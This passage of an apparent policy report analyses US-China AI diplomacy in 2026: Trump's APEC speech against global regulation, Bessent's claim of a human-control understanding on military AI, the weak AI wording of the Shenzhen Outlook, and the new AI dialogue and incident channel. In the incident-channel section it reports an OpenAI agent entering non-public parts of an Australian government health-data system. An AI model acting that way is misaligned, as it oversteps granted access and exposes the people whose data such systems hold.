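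The administration's alternative to global rules is to spread American technology. The site menu on The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release about Trump's interview from Shenzhen, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among his top priorities. 楊 reports that an American "SI Exports Program" is promoting the technology in the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei, all of them APEC members. In one case, the Philippine defence department signed a $37 million contract with an American company. Countries that use American systems also take on many of American companies' choices about safety, privacy and what a model will refuse to do. Washington can therefore influence how AI works abroad without negotiating global rules.

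### Reasons for refusing, and a problem with them

The administration has given three main reasons for its position. Rules slow down a technology that is making people richer and might cure diseases. International officials are not elected, so Americans could not vote them out if they regulated badly. Authoritarian governments also belong to the same organisations as democracies, which lets China help write rules that its own companies may then ignore.

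The last reason is the most persuasive, because nobody has yet shown how inspectors could reliably check what a foreign laboratory is training in its own data centres. If one country keeps an unverifiable promise and the other breaks it, the first falls behind. The argument about growth is weaker because it applies mainly to heavy or badly designed rules. A duty to warn other governments about a system that has escaped control would do little to slow growth.

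Even if all three reasons are sound, the United States cannot manage AI's "bad elements" alone, because American law does not govern laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou. People anywhere can remove the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and use it against American targets. So the US government has an interest in what Chinese companies do, however much it dislikes international bureaucracy.

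The administration's practical answer seems to be to deal with Beijing directly. This is sensible as far as it goes, since two governments can agree far more easily than the UN's 193 members. But an agreement with China that does more than pass on warnings would have to limit what American companies may do, which would make it an international rule that controls SI. It is unclear from Trump's speech whether he would accept such a rule. He could sign a strict agreement with Xi if he objects only to who writes the rules, but if he objects to the limits themselves, he would have the same objection to a deal with Xi as to a UN rule.

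A bargain between two powers would also exclude other countries. Days before the speech, Business Standard reports, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to seek American licences for advanced AI chips. The first four are APEC members. Trump promised that no outsider would control America's AI, but the rule would let his government decide which advanced chips data centres in those member economies could have.

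## What US officials said the two leaders agreed

Within two days of Trump's speech against globalist regulation, he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told American journalists four times that the two presidents agreed on AI safety. Their descriptions of the agreement ranged from shared support for guardrails to a rule about military operations. Neither government seems to have published the text of any such agreement.

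### Trump's three descriptions

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's interview with NBC on 19 November, after he met Xi. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying he and Xi had talked about SI and that "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". Guardrails here are limits that both countries would accept while they continue to compete.

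BigGo is a site that repackages other outlets' news, and its quotations have probably been translated into another language and back. It converts dollar sums into yen, and it quotes Trump as saying at APEC that he opposed rules to "control and suppress" SI, while American reporters quoted him as saying "control or stifle". So "minimum guardrails" is probably close to what he told NBC, but may not be exact.

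BigGo's headline is less reliable than its quotation. According to the headline, the two leaders agreed on guardrails, but in the quotation Trump says only that they think guardrails are a good idea, then adds that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo takes him to mean the definition of "minimum", though he could also have meant the definition of SI. The same article reports that the leaders agreed to keep a trade truce that expires in January, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects the fate of the truce to depend on their next meeting. BigGo seems rather quick to report a topic of conversation as an agreement.

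Trump went a little further on Fox News the same day. He said that he and Xi both favoured AI regulation aimed at safety and planned to work together on "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026), a Dutch news agency report. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promoted a Fox interview that aired live on Thursday morning, Shenzhen time, hours before Trump met Xi. The "reasonable rules" remarks probably came from a later interview, because Trump also described what he and Xi had discussed.

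Trump did not explain what would make a rule reasonable, but he gave a hint when asked about working with Democrats on AI regulation. He said he would not veto reasonable safeguards but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). If he applies the same test to an agreement with China, he will accept rules that cost American companies little and refuse most others.

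Trump's firmest statement came at a White House news conference on the 20th, when he said he had agreed with Xi to draw up common safety rules. This wording comes from Sputnik's Chinese translation, and even here the rules do not exist yet. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026) gives a weaker account of the same news conference, in which Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, and draws partly on CBS News. Sputnik translated Trump's words and Global Times paraphrased them, so it is hard to tell how definite he was.

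Trump's news conference lasted nearly an hour and a half and covered data centres, health care, film tax breaks and air traffic control, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*. The setting did not encourage precision. Trump also expressed respect for Shenzhen's metal roadside guardrails. On AI, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Leaders do not usually talk this way about something they intend to regulate together. The White House release about the event, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), mentions healthcare in its full headline but not AI.

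Trump said in the NBC interview that he liked the idea of guardrails, and at the later news conference that he had agreed to write rules. He did not meet Xi again between the two. He may have been cautious at first and more open later, but it is more likely that the agreement was exaggerated in the retelling, or that translators and reporters made it sound firmer.

Trump's earlier remarks are another reason for caution. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, he said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked what kind, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). But in late September, around the time of Xi's state visit to Washington, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies,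 as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. He may well change his position again before anyone drafts a rule.

### Bessent's military understanding

Bessent made the most specific claim of the four. He told the business channel CNBC on the 20th that the two presidents had agreed on a limit to military AI, and he counted it among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the limit:

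- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Bessent used all three phrasings in one interview. He seems to have meant them as one idea, but they differ in scope. A rule about "any" military decision would cover even a single drone choosing where to fly. A rule about major actions would cover all of a large attack, including each choice of target, while a rule about launching operations would cover only the start. Negotiators could argue over which of these the presidents had accepted.

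Reuters adds that the understanding requires "other safeguards" as well as human involvement, but doesn't list any. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, although in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said cyberattackers were using them. The two positions are compatible, since distrust often leads rivals to agree on limits, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles.

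Bessent runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon, and deals with Beijing mostly on money and trade. The Chinese readout of the meeting lists four Chinese participants "and others". The four handle the party's central administration, foreign policy, economic policy and the province of Guangdong, and none is a military officer. Presidents can agree on a principle without military officers present, but a detailed military agreement would normally involve the armed forces bound by it.

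American media reported that officials had put three AI topics on the agenda for the May summit in Beijing, according to The Wire China: autonomous weapons, unexpected behaviour by AI systems, and the misuse of open-source tools by groups other than governments. No official confirmed that list. If it is right, the two governments had been preparing to discuss military AI for at least six months, which makes Bessent's account more believable.

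### What the Chinese government has confirmed

The Chinese readout mentions AI only in Xi's sentence on human control and Trump's wish for cooperation on "super intelligence". It records no agreement on military or civilian AI. The only new joint decision in the version from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone is the action plan for US-China relations.

The plan is meant to build what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability means that neither side could gain by striking first. Chinese officials seem to use the term more broadly, for a rivalry that stays within predictable limits. Xi told Trump that they should cooperate in more areas and reduce the number of problems between them. A rule on military AI would fit well in such a plan, but the readout gives no deadline or list of subjects and does not identify who will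 write it.

Beijing has not announced an AI agreement from Shenzhen, although it usually publicizes such agreements. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, it published a list of eight outcomes that included an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). If Chinese officials had regarded the conversation in Shenzhen as an agreement on AI, they would probably have announced it in the same way.

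Shen and Wang, reporting Trump's news conference for Chinese state media on the 21st, neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. They quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological lead. They did not mention Bessent's claim about military decisions. A statement by the Chinese embassy in Washington repeated what Xi had said and was not a comment on Trump's Fox interview. Nieuws.nl places the statement beside the interview, which makes it look like a response, but News Made Clear links the same words to the readout on the embassy's website.

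The US government does not seem to have issued a fact sheet on Shenzhen either, which is odd if the trip produced an understanding that Bessent ranked among its main achievements.

Most likely, Xi raised human control over AI, Trump agreed with the general idea, and the two discussed weapons as an obvious case. Each side then probably told the public what suited it. This would be consistent with both Bessent's account and the Chinese readout. It would mean that the presidents share an opinion but have not yet made a commitment that either could accuse the other of breaking.

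### Proposing a target and launching a strike

Bessent's wording matters most where AI already does much of the work but a person gives the final order. Suppose a country plans to attack two hundred missile launchers along an enemy coast. Its forces could use AI in two ways.

In a proposing system, the software searches satellite images, finds the launchers, and recommends a weapon for each. An officer approves or rejects every recommendation, and crews fire only at approved targets. In a firing system, the same software controls the missiles and fires whenever it calculates a high enough probability that it has found a launcher.

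A ban on AI acting alone in major military actions would allow a system that only proposes an action and forbid one that fires on its own. Cases between these two are harder to decide, and the result depends on which of Bessent's three versions is used.

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
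|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposes 200 targets and an officer checks each one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI proposes 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list with one click | Allowed if a click counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A commander orders the attack, then AI picks the targets and fires | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed on a literal reading |
| AI begins the attack without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
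| AI fires one missile at a patrol boat without an order | Forbidden | Allowed unless this is "major" | Allowed unless this is "major" |

If a commander orders an attack and leaves the rest to the software, Bessent's sentence about launching operations would permit it, because a human was involved at the launch, but his sentence about autonomy would forbid it. This case is much closer to what armed forces might do than an AI system starting a war by itself, which everyone can agree to forbid and neither country is known to want.

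The meaning of "involved" also matters for the proposing system, which looks safe in the table. An officer with two hours to review two hundred targets has 36 seconds for each. People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. An officer who approves everything at that speed is formally involved, but the software has in effect chosen the targets. A stricter rule could require a minimum time for each decision, or evidence other than the software's recommendation.

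Bessent's "involved" is as vague as Xi's "control". It could mean that a person must approve each attack, that a person supervises the system and can stop it, or just that somebody switched it on. Earlier documents from both governments are also loosely worded. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve every shot. A 2018 Chinese position paper described the autonomous weapons that concerned China as, among other things, impossible to stop once started, a feature few armies would want in a weapon.

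"Major" has no agreed meaning either. It could refer to the likely number of deaths, the kind of target, or the risk of starting a larger war. Sinking a single patrol boat is a small action by most measures, but in the Taiwan Strait it could start a large conflict. Some defences also have to act faster than people can. Warships have for decades had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and no navy is likely to give them up. Bessent may have said "major" to allow an exception for small or defensive actions.

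It also isn't clear whether Bessent would count an AI cyberattack that shut down a city's electricity as a major military action, although he brought up cyberattacks himself. Such an attack could do more harm than many air strikes.

Even if negotiators settled the definitions, neither side could easily check that the other was keeping its word. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting that a technician could change in minutes. Inspectors would need to see code and records that both armed forces keep secret, and the records could be false. The two governments could more realistically exchange their written rules for military AI and explain incidents to each other afterwards. These measures would build some confidence but would not detect determined cheating.

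The understanding would also not address most AI risks. It would not apply to criminals who use a model to attack a bank, or to a company that loses control of its system. It would not affect how either country trains and releases its civilian models, some of which its armed forces might later adopt.

### The nuclear precedent and the UN decision

The two countries have agreed on human control once before. On 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit in Lima, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for caution in developing military AI. Both governments reported the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, though it was not a treaty and included no means of verification. The agreement Bessent described would extend the principle from nuclear weapons to all major military action, but so far only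 the American side has announced it.

Nuclear weapons are the easier case. A government either uses one or does not, so nobody has to define "major", and very few people in each country can give the order. The 2024 statement still leaves a gap like the one around the proposing system, because it covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. If an AI warning system misidentified a harmless signal as an incoming attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would still decide whether to launch, but based on false information.

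The leaders also showed in Shenzhen that they could put a military principle in writing. The joint declaration from the three-way talks with Putin states that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Shen and Wang note. Officials could reuse that wording from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who used it in 1985. They also had wording on AI from Lima, but Beijing did not repeat it in its account of Xi's meeting with Trump. This is a further sign that Bessent was describing a conversation rather than a negotiated text.

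On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a larger group of governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The conference did not decide whether they will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

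The conference works by consensus, so either the United States or China could have blocked the decision, but neither did. This was a notable concession for the Trump administration, which had just rejected globalist regulation of SI, though it risked little because the rules may turn out to be voluntary. The experts will have to define the terms that Bessent left open, especially how much human involvement is enough. If the United States and China agreed on a definition first, other governments would find it hard to ignore. If they can't agree, two years of drafting in Geneva may not get much further than the previous thirteen years did.

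### The next meetings

Xi and Trump should have a chance to say more in mid-December, when they plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. In September, each said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. China had also announced that the next round of the two countries' AI dialogue would take place in November, and officials could use those talks to produce a draft text based on what the presidents said.

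Trade will limit the time the leaders have for AI in Miami. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and decide what happens to the truce, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting from "a very realistic point of view". The United States will host this time, and it could settle much of the doubt about his account by publishing a sentence on military AI that Beijing also publishes.

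## What the summit's joint documents say about AI

Xi and Trump published no joint text about their conversation, so Bessent's account of it is hard to check. The full group of APEC leaders did put what they agreed about AI in writing. In the Shenzhen Outlook, their main text from the summit, they urge members to adopt and invest in new technology. It contains one sentence about the risks and none about keeping AI under human control.

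### An "Outlook" where China expected a declaration

On 13 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China expected the leaders to adopt a "Shenzhen Declaration" and achieve more practical results in several fields, including AI. Her remarks appear in *China erwartet Verabschiedung von Shenzhen-Erklärung von APEC-Staats- und -Regierungschefs* (2026), a German-language report by the Chinese state radio broadcaster CRI. The leaders issued an "Outlook" instead, and neither China nor APEC seems to have explained why. A government that disliked the draft may have asked for "Outlook" because it sounds less like a commitment, but this is a guess.

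The change of name made little practical difference, because a declaration would not have been binding either. APEC's own website has a page headed "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration". All 21 members, including the United States and China, still adopted the text, according to Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026).

In *Shenzhen APEC*, a column for the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, Singh (2026) gives China some credit for getting everyone to take part and sign up. He counts three accompanying documents, on trade, innovation and connectivity, and 50 outcomes from China's year as chair. China compiled the list of outcomes itself, so the other members may not have endorsed every item.

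To reach unanimity, the leaders had to leave some things out. The title of the Jiji report indicates that they omitted the World Trade Organization (WTO) for the second year running, although Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said she had stressed the need to work on reforming it. When the WTO was first omitted, in 2025, analysts quoted by GDN Online said the result reflected Washington's views. Stronger language on AI safety may also have been left out in Shenzhen, but no draft is public, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone proposed it.

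### The passages on AI

AI appears by name mainly in official titles. The leaders mention the APEC AI Initiative, which they adopted in 2025, and a 2026 meeting of digital and AI ministers. Elsewhere in the English text they write about "digital and emerging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI, online payments and much else. The table lists the passages relevant to AI. The English quotations come from the text released by Xinhua and Chinese embassies. The last two rows come from the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026).

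| Subject | What the leaders do | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| APEC's discussions of technology, including the AI Initiative | "commend" them | Nothing new |
| A separate statement on technology and jobs | "endorse" it | Work by an APEC working group |
| Using emerging technologies in trade | "are also committed to harnessing the benefits" | No specific measure |
| Data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of technology | "encourage economies to address" them | Nothing; each member decides |
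| "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and wider adoption | "will support" them | No specific measure |
| Infrastructure for these technologies | "will continue to invest" | No sum or date |
| Energy for these technologies | Encourage voluntary cooperation and support a reliable, affordable supply | No target |
| The 2026 meeting of digital and AI ministers | Note that it took place | Nothing |

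The leaders used their firmest verbs for building and using AI. On infrastructure they wrote "we will", though the word "continue" indicates that the work was already under way. On risks they only encouraged one another to act, so a member that does nothing breaks no commitment.

The three risks they listed are narrow as well. Data breaches, scams and malicious misuse are mostly security problems, in which a person steals something or turns a tool against somebody. If a company's AI agent broke into another firm's computers without being told to, that would not clearly count as "deliberate misuse", but it is the kind of failure that Xi's request for human control would address. The Outlook's closest phrase to human control is "human-centric innovation", which usually means that technology should serve people's needs, not that people should be able to stop it.

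The Chinese and English versions also differ in the sentence on risks. In Chinese, the leaders warn against deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" (人工智能和其他新兴技术). In the English copy on the website of the Chinese embassy in Sierra Leone, the warning covers "digital and emerging technologies" and does not name AI. APEC works in English, so members presumably negotiated the English wording. The Chinese translators may have used an earlier draft, or added AI because they thought the sentence referred to it.

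### What changed after Gyeongju

The leaders had adopted the AI Initiative alongside their declaration a year earlier in Gyeongju, South Korea (China Daily, 2025). It runs from 2026 to 2030 and aims to spread AI through members' economies, teach people to use it, and attract investment in data centres and the power they need. Most of the actions APEC lists under these goals are things members "encourage", "promote" or "share". Members may, for example, voluntarily review how ready they are for AI and how it is affecting them.

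In one action, titled "Secure and Reliable Adoption", the leaders said they would continue efforts to enhance AI's "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability". This is the closest they came to addressing safety in Gyeongju, and they tied it to policies on the workforce, education and training. They did not mention testing, accidents or misuse, or use the word "risk" anywhere in the document.

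The Initiative contains a few things that outsiders can check. South Korea decided to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which it would fund and run itself. APEC's digital economy and telecommunications groups are to review progress every year and complete a final review in 2030, when Singapore hosts APEC. These reviews will track whether members carry out the Initiative, so they are unlikely to examine whether any particular AI system is safe.

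The only safety language the leaders added in Shenzhen was the sentence on misuse. They did not repeat the earlier line about trustworthiness and reliability, but they left the Initiative in force.

The other new element is employment. In the statement on technology and jobs, whose English text Xinhua and the embassies published, the leaders support retraining, the use of technology to match workers with vacancies, and help for small businesses that want to go digital. They also promise, in unusually direct terms, to "protect the rights of workers". The word "safety" occurs once in the statement's six paragraphs, in "occupational safety and health". APEC's working group on human resources will lead the follow-up and report on it each year. The group is well suited to overseeing training programmes, but governments would be unlikely to choose it for work on dangerous AI systems.

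Parts of the jobs statement look like the 2025 Initiative with "AI" taken out.

| AI Initiative, 2025 | Jobs statement, 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Building AI Capacities at All Levels" | "building digital and emerging technologies capabilities at all levels" |
| "navigate the AI transition" | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
| "digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge" | "digital and emerging technologies literacy and foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" |

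The last phrase is so clumsy that somebody probably replaced the word. The opening of the leaders' main text changed in a similar way. The Gyeongju Declaration (APEC, 2025) named AI in its second paragraph as a technology with "profound and long-term implications" for APEC's members. In the same place, the Outlook refers to "technological breakthroughs" that contribute to growth.

A likely reason is the Trump administration's preference for "super intelligence". By November, American officials were avoiding "AI", while most other governments still used it. A vaguer phrase would have let everyone sign without agreeing on a term. The dispute would also explain why "AI" remained in the title of the Initiative and the name of the ministers' meeting, which members had settled before the White House announced the new term in September. The drafters may instead have wanted to cover more kinds of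 technology, but they could have done that by writing "AI and other emerging technologies", as the Chinese translators did.

### Chen Xu's consensus

Two days before the leaders adopted these texts, Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials, announced an important consensus on AI-related issues. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes him as saying that members had held in-depth discussions "on a wide range of issues", including safe deployment. The reporter went further and wrote that APEC's members "are focused on" the safe deployment and responsible application of AI.

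The consensus Chen described was on AI in general, and he did not say that it covered safety. Stan's (2026) article for the technology site The Next Web combines consensus and safety in its headline, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*. Stan also notes that Chen gave no details of what members had agreed, and that he said China wanted an ambitious outcome document.

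The final texts support some of this. All members adopted the Outlook, so they did reach a consensus. Chen had said that they discussed the role of data in AI's growth, and the leaders recognised "the vital role of data in powering digital transformation". "Responsible application" became "responsible approaches", which they did not define. The phrase "safe deployment" does not appear in the English texts.

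The leaders do support a "secure innovation ecosystem" in the Outlook, but that is much less than agreeing that developers should check an AI system before they release it. An innovation ecosystem is the network of companies, laboratories and investors that produces new technology. Chen could reply that this is a matter of translation, since he was probably speaking Chinese and using *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security" and also appears in the Chinese version of the Outlook. But with either meaning, the word in that phrase describes the network, not AI systems.

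He may also have been thinking of meetings earlier in the year. APEC announced on 23 July that its digital and AI ministers had issued a joint statement. The next day, a forum in Chengdu, China, issued another, which encourages cooperation in four areas. APEC puts secure development first among them and describes the forum's aim as AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". Business leaders and researchers took part alongside ministers and officials, so the forum's statement carries less weight than one from governments alone.

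If officials reached a fuller consensus on safety, it stayed below the leaders' level. In the Chinese text of the Outlook, the leaders praise the results of the foreign and trade ministers' meeting but only note that the digital and AI ministers met. Chen's announcement accurately described what officials had discussed, but it overstated what the leaders would sign on safety.

### Why the United States could agree

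The United States endorsed both the Gyeongju and the Shenzhen texts. The leaders of all 21 members issued the 2025 Gyeongju declaration, according to APEC (2025), and the AI Initiative adopted with it opens in their name. A year later the American delegation joined the others in commending the Initiative, so the Trump administration has in effect approved it twice.

These texts are consistent with Trump's promise, at the same summit, to oppose "globalist regulation", because they place no obligations on companies and give no body the power to inspect laboratories. In the Initiative, the leaders also acknowledge "different approaches to their respective AI policies", which leaves China free to regulate its companies strictly and the United States free not to regulate its own.

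The texts are voluntary, but that cannot fully explain why the US administration accepted them, because it voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, which cannot bind anyone either. In APEC, the United States can block any sentence it dislikes, whereas at the UN other governments outvoted it.

The content also suits Washington better. In Shenzhen the leaders promoted "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", more investment and faster adoption, all of which would fit in the White House's AI plan. The UN panel has to report on AI's risks as well as its benefits, but the APEC leaders did not ask anyone for such a report. A harder test would be a more demanding voluntary text, for instance one that asked developers to let outsiders examine their strongest models before release. APEC did not attempt one, so American consent in Shenzhen is poor evidence of what Trump would accept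 in a deal with Xi.

### The declaration by Xi, Trump and Putin

The declaration that the three presidents issued after their talks does not mention AI, even though Putin had raised AI governance during the talks. Besides the petroleum plan and the nuclear dialogue, the text published by Xinhua includes a commitment to reform the UN and a warning to the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, finds only general principles in the declaration, with no specific measures on the UN or nuclear weapons. The nuclear dialogue could eventually cover the use of AI in systems that warn of an attack, but the presidents listed no topics for it.

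## The September White House summit and the AI channel

The channel for AI incidents came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. He did not mention it in Shenzhen eight weeks later. Most of the agreements on AI between Xi and Trump that both governments confirm date from the Washington visit.

Trump visited Beijing in May, where he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden.

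Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, expected limited results from the summit but thought a channel for sharing observations about AI incidents would be an important start, ThePrint reported in early September. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side was worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. The summit produced the channel Sacks described but nothing to address the Chinese concern about US regulation.

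### What the presidents said in Washington

On 24 September, before the talks began, Trump posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seems to have meant that prosecutors at the Department of Justice (DOJ) could enforce existing law and that developers needed no new rules. On 22 September he had told the UN that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it.

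In public remarks at the White House, Xi said "we" had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as "some openness to setting boundaries", which seems about right, since Xi did not propose a particular boundary.

The two then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. According to the Chinese readout, which Stan quotes, Xi said the countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, and should not "guard against each other". He said they could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He repeated that AI must stay under human control and asked for a "people-centred" approach so that the technology would serve human progress.

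Trump was much warmer in this readout than in his post. According to Chinese officials, he said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The White House had not published its own account of the conversation by the next morning, so the warmer version comes from a Chinese paraphrase. It may still be accurate, because Trump was willing to talk about AI with Xi but unwilling to accept limits on American companies, and a polite summary of that position could look very much like the Chinese one.

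### A dialogue and a channel

The two governments agreed to create an AI dialogue and an AI incident channel, which news reports often treat as one. The dialogue is for officials to meet and exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The channel is for one government to contact the other when an AI incident occurs. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American announcement, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items. The channel is therefore better supported than Bessent's later claim about military AI.

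The announcements were very short, and officials have added little since.

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | Bessent led the American work on the channel | The office and staff on either side |
| What does it cover? | "Incidents" involving AI | What counts as an incident |
| What must each side do? | Bessent expects swift warnings of serious incidents | Deadlines, contents of a warning, what happens next |
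| How often do officials meet? | They planned a round of the dialogue for November | A regular schedule, or a date for that round |

Bessent focused on the AI channel at talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is less clear who leads the channel on the Chinese side. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry isn't in charge. The commerce ministry may be, since it had announced the pre-summit talks on AI.

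This would be a change from 2024, when White House and State Department officials led the Geneva talks for the United States and the foreign ministry's department for North America led them for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Economic officials from the two countries meet often, which could help keep the new dialogue going. But they do not specialize in testing AI systems, and a dispute over tariffs could more easily interrupt their work on AI.

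Stan reports that before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua uses a broader phrase, "AI-related incidents". Neither government has published a threshold for what counts as an incident.

A case from June 2026 illustrates why the threshold matters. An OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-data system. OpenAI did not notice until August and did not email the Australian authorities until 10 September, according to the Chinese state broadcaster 央视网. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

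If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing in June or July, because OpenAI did not yet know. From August, a warning would have depended on whether OpenAI told the US government, whether a break-in without stolen personal records was serious enough, and how quickly Washington had to act. Meanwhile, Chinese security staff might have found an intruder coming from American computers and blamed American spies. EconoTimes cites a similar warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a government could misread a technical accident as an attack. In such a case, the channel might be most useful to the victim, who could use it to ask what was happening.

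The two governments also have not said which line they would use for a military mistake caused by AI. 央视网 relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, and that an officer checked the claim just in time. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, CBS News reports.

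Some people have likened the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually an encrypted telegraph link. American and Soviet representatives signed the agreement for it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by August. The AI channel is less clearly defined. American and Chinese officials still have to decide what it is for, while the hotline's users knew that its main purpose was to prevent a nuclear war.

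**What the November round was supposed to settle.** Chinese officials involved in the talks said time had been very short in September, so the two sides left the specifics for November. This comes from 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a social media account linked to Chinese state television. It proposes that the two governments agree on:

- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control
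- which incidents they must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens when a government fails to report one

A penalty for failing to report would be a large step, because it would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy. But the article is not an official agenda, and the account may have been suggesting ideas to gauge the reaction.

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a direct way to report serious incidents, which is where the two sides' agendas overlap most.

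The United States and China are likely to clash over what role other countries should play in the work. The 玉渊谭天 article calls for more countries' voices to be heard. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already ruled this out. Stan reports that he wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump's attack in Shenzhen on "globalist regulation" was therefore not a retreat from the September agreement.

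### Whether the dialogue has met

Officials had probably held one round of the AI dialogue before the presidents announced it. Both governments called the November session the "next" one, and the commerce ministry reported a "first dialogue" on AI, according to a Chinese state television headline of 24 September linked from 玉渊谭天's article. If that was the earlier round, it was part of the trade talks before the summit.

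It is unclear whether the November round took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, the day before the APEC leaders' meeting opened. Neither seems to have reported a round by early December. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the November round. They may also have met without announcing it, or missed the date.

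Accounts conflict on whether the incident channel was already running. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was, in a programme posted online on 5 October. More than a month later, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides were setting up. His account is probably more reliable because he had worked on the channel himself, though the two governments could have had a provisional contact in place while they negotiated the rest.

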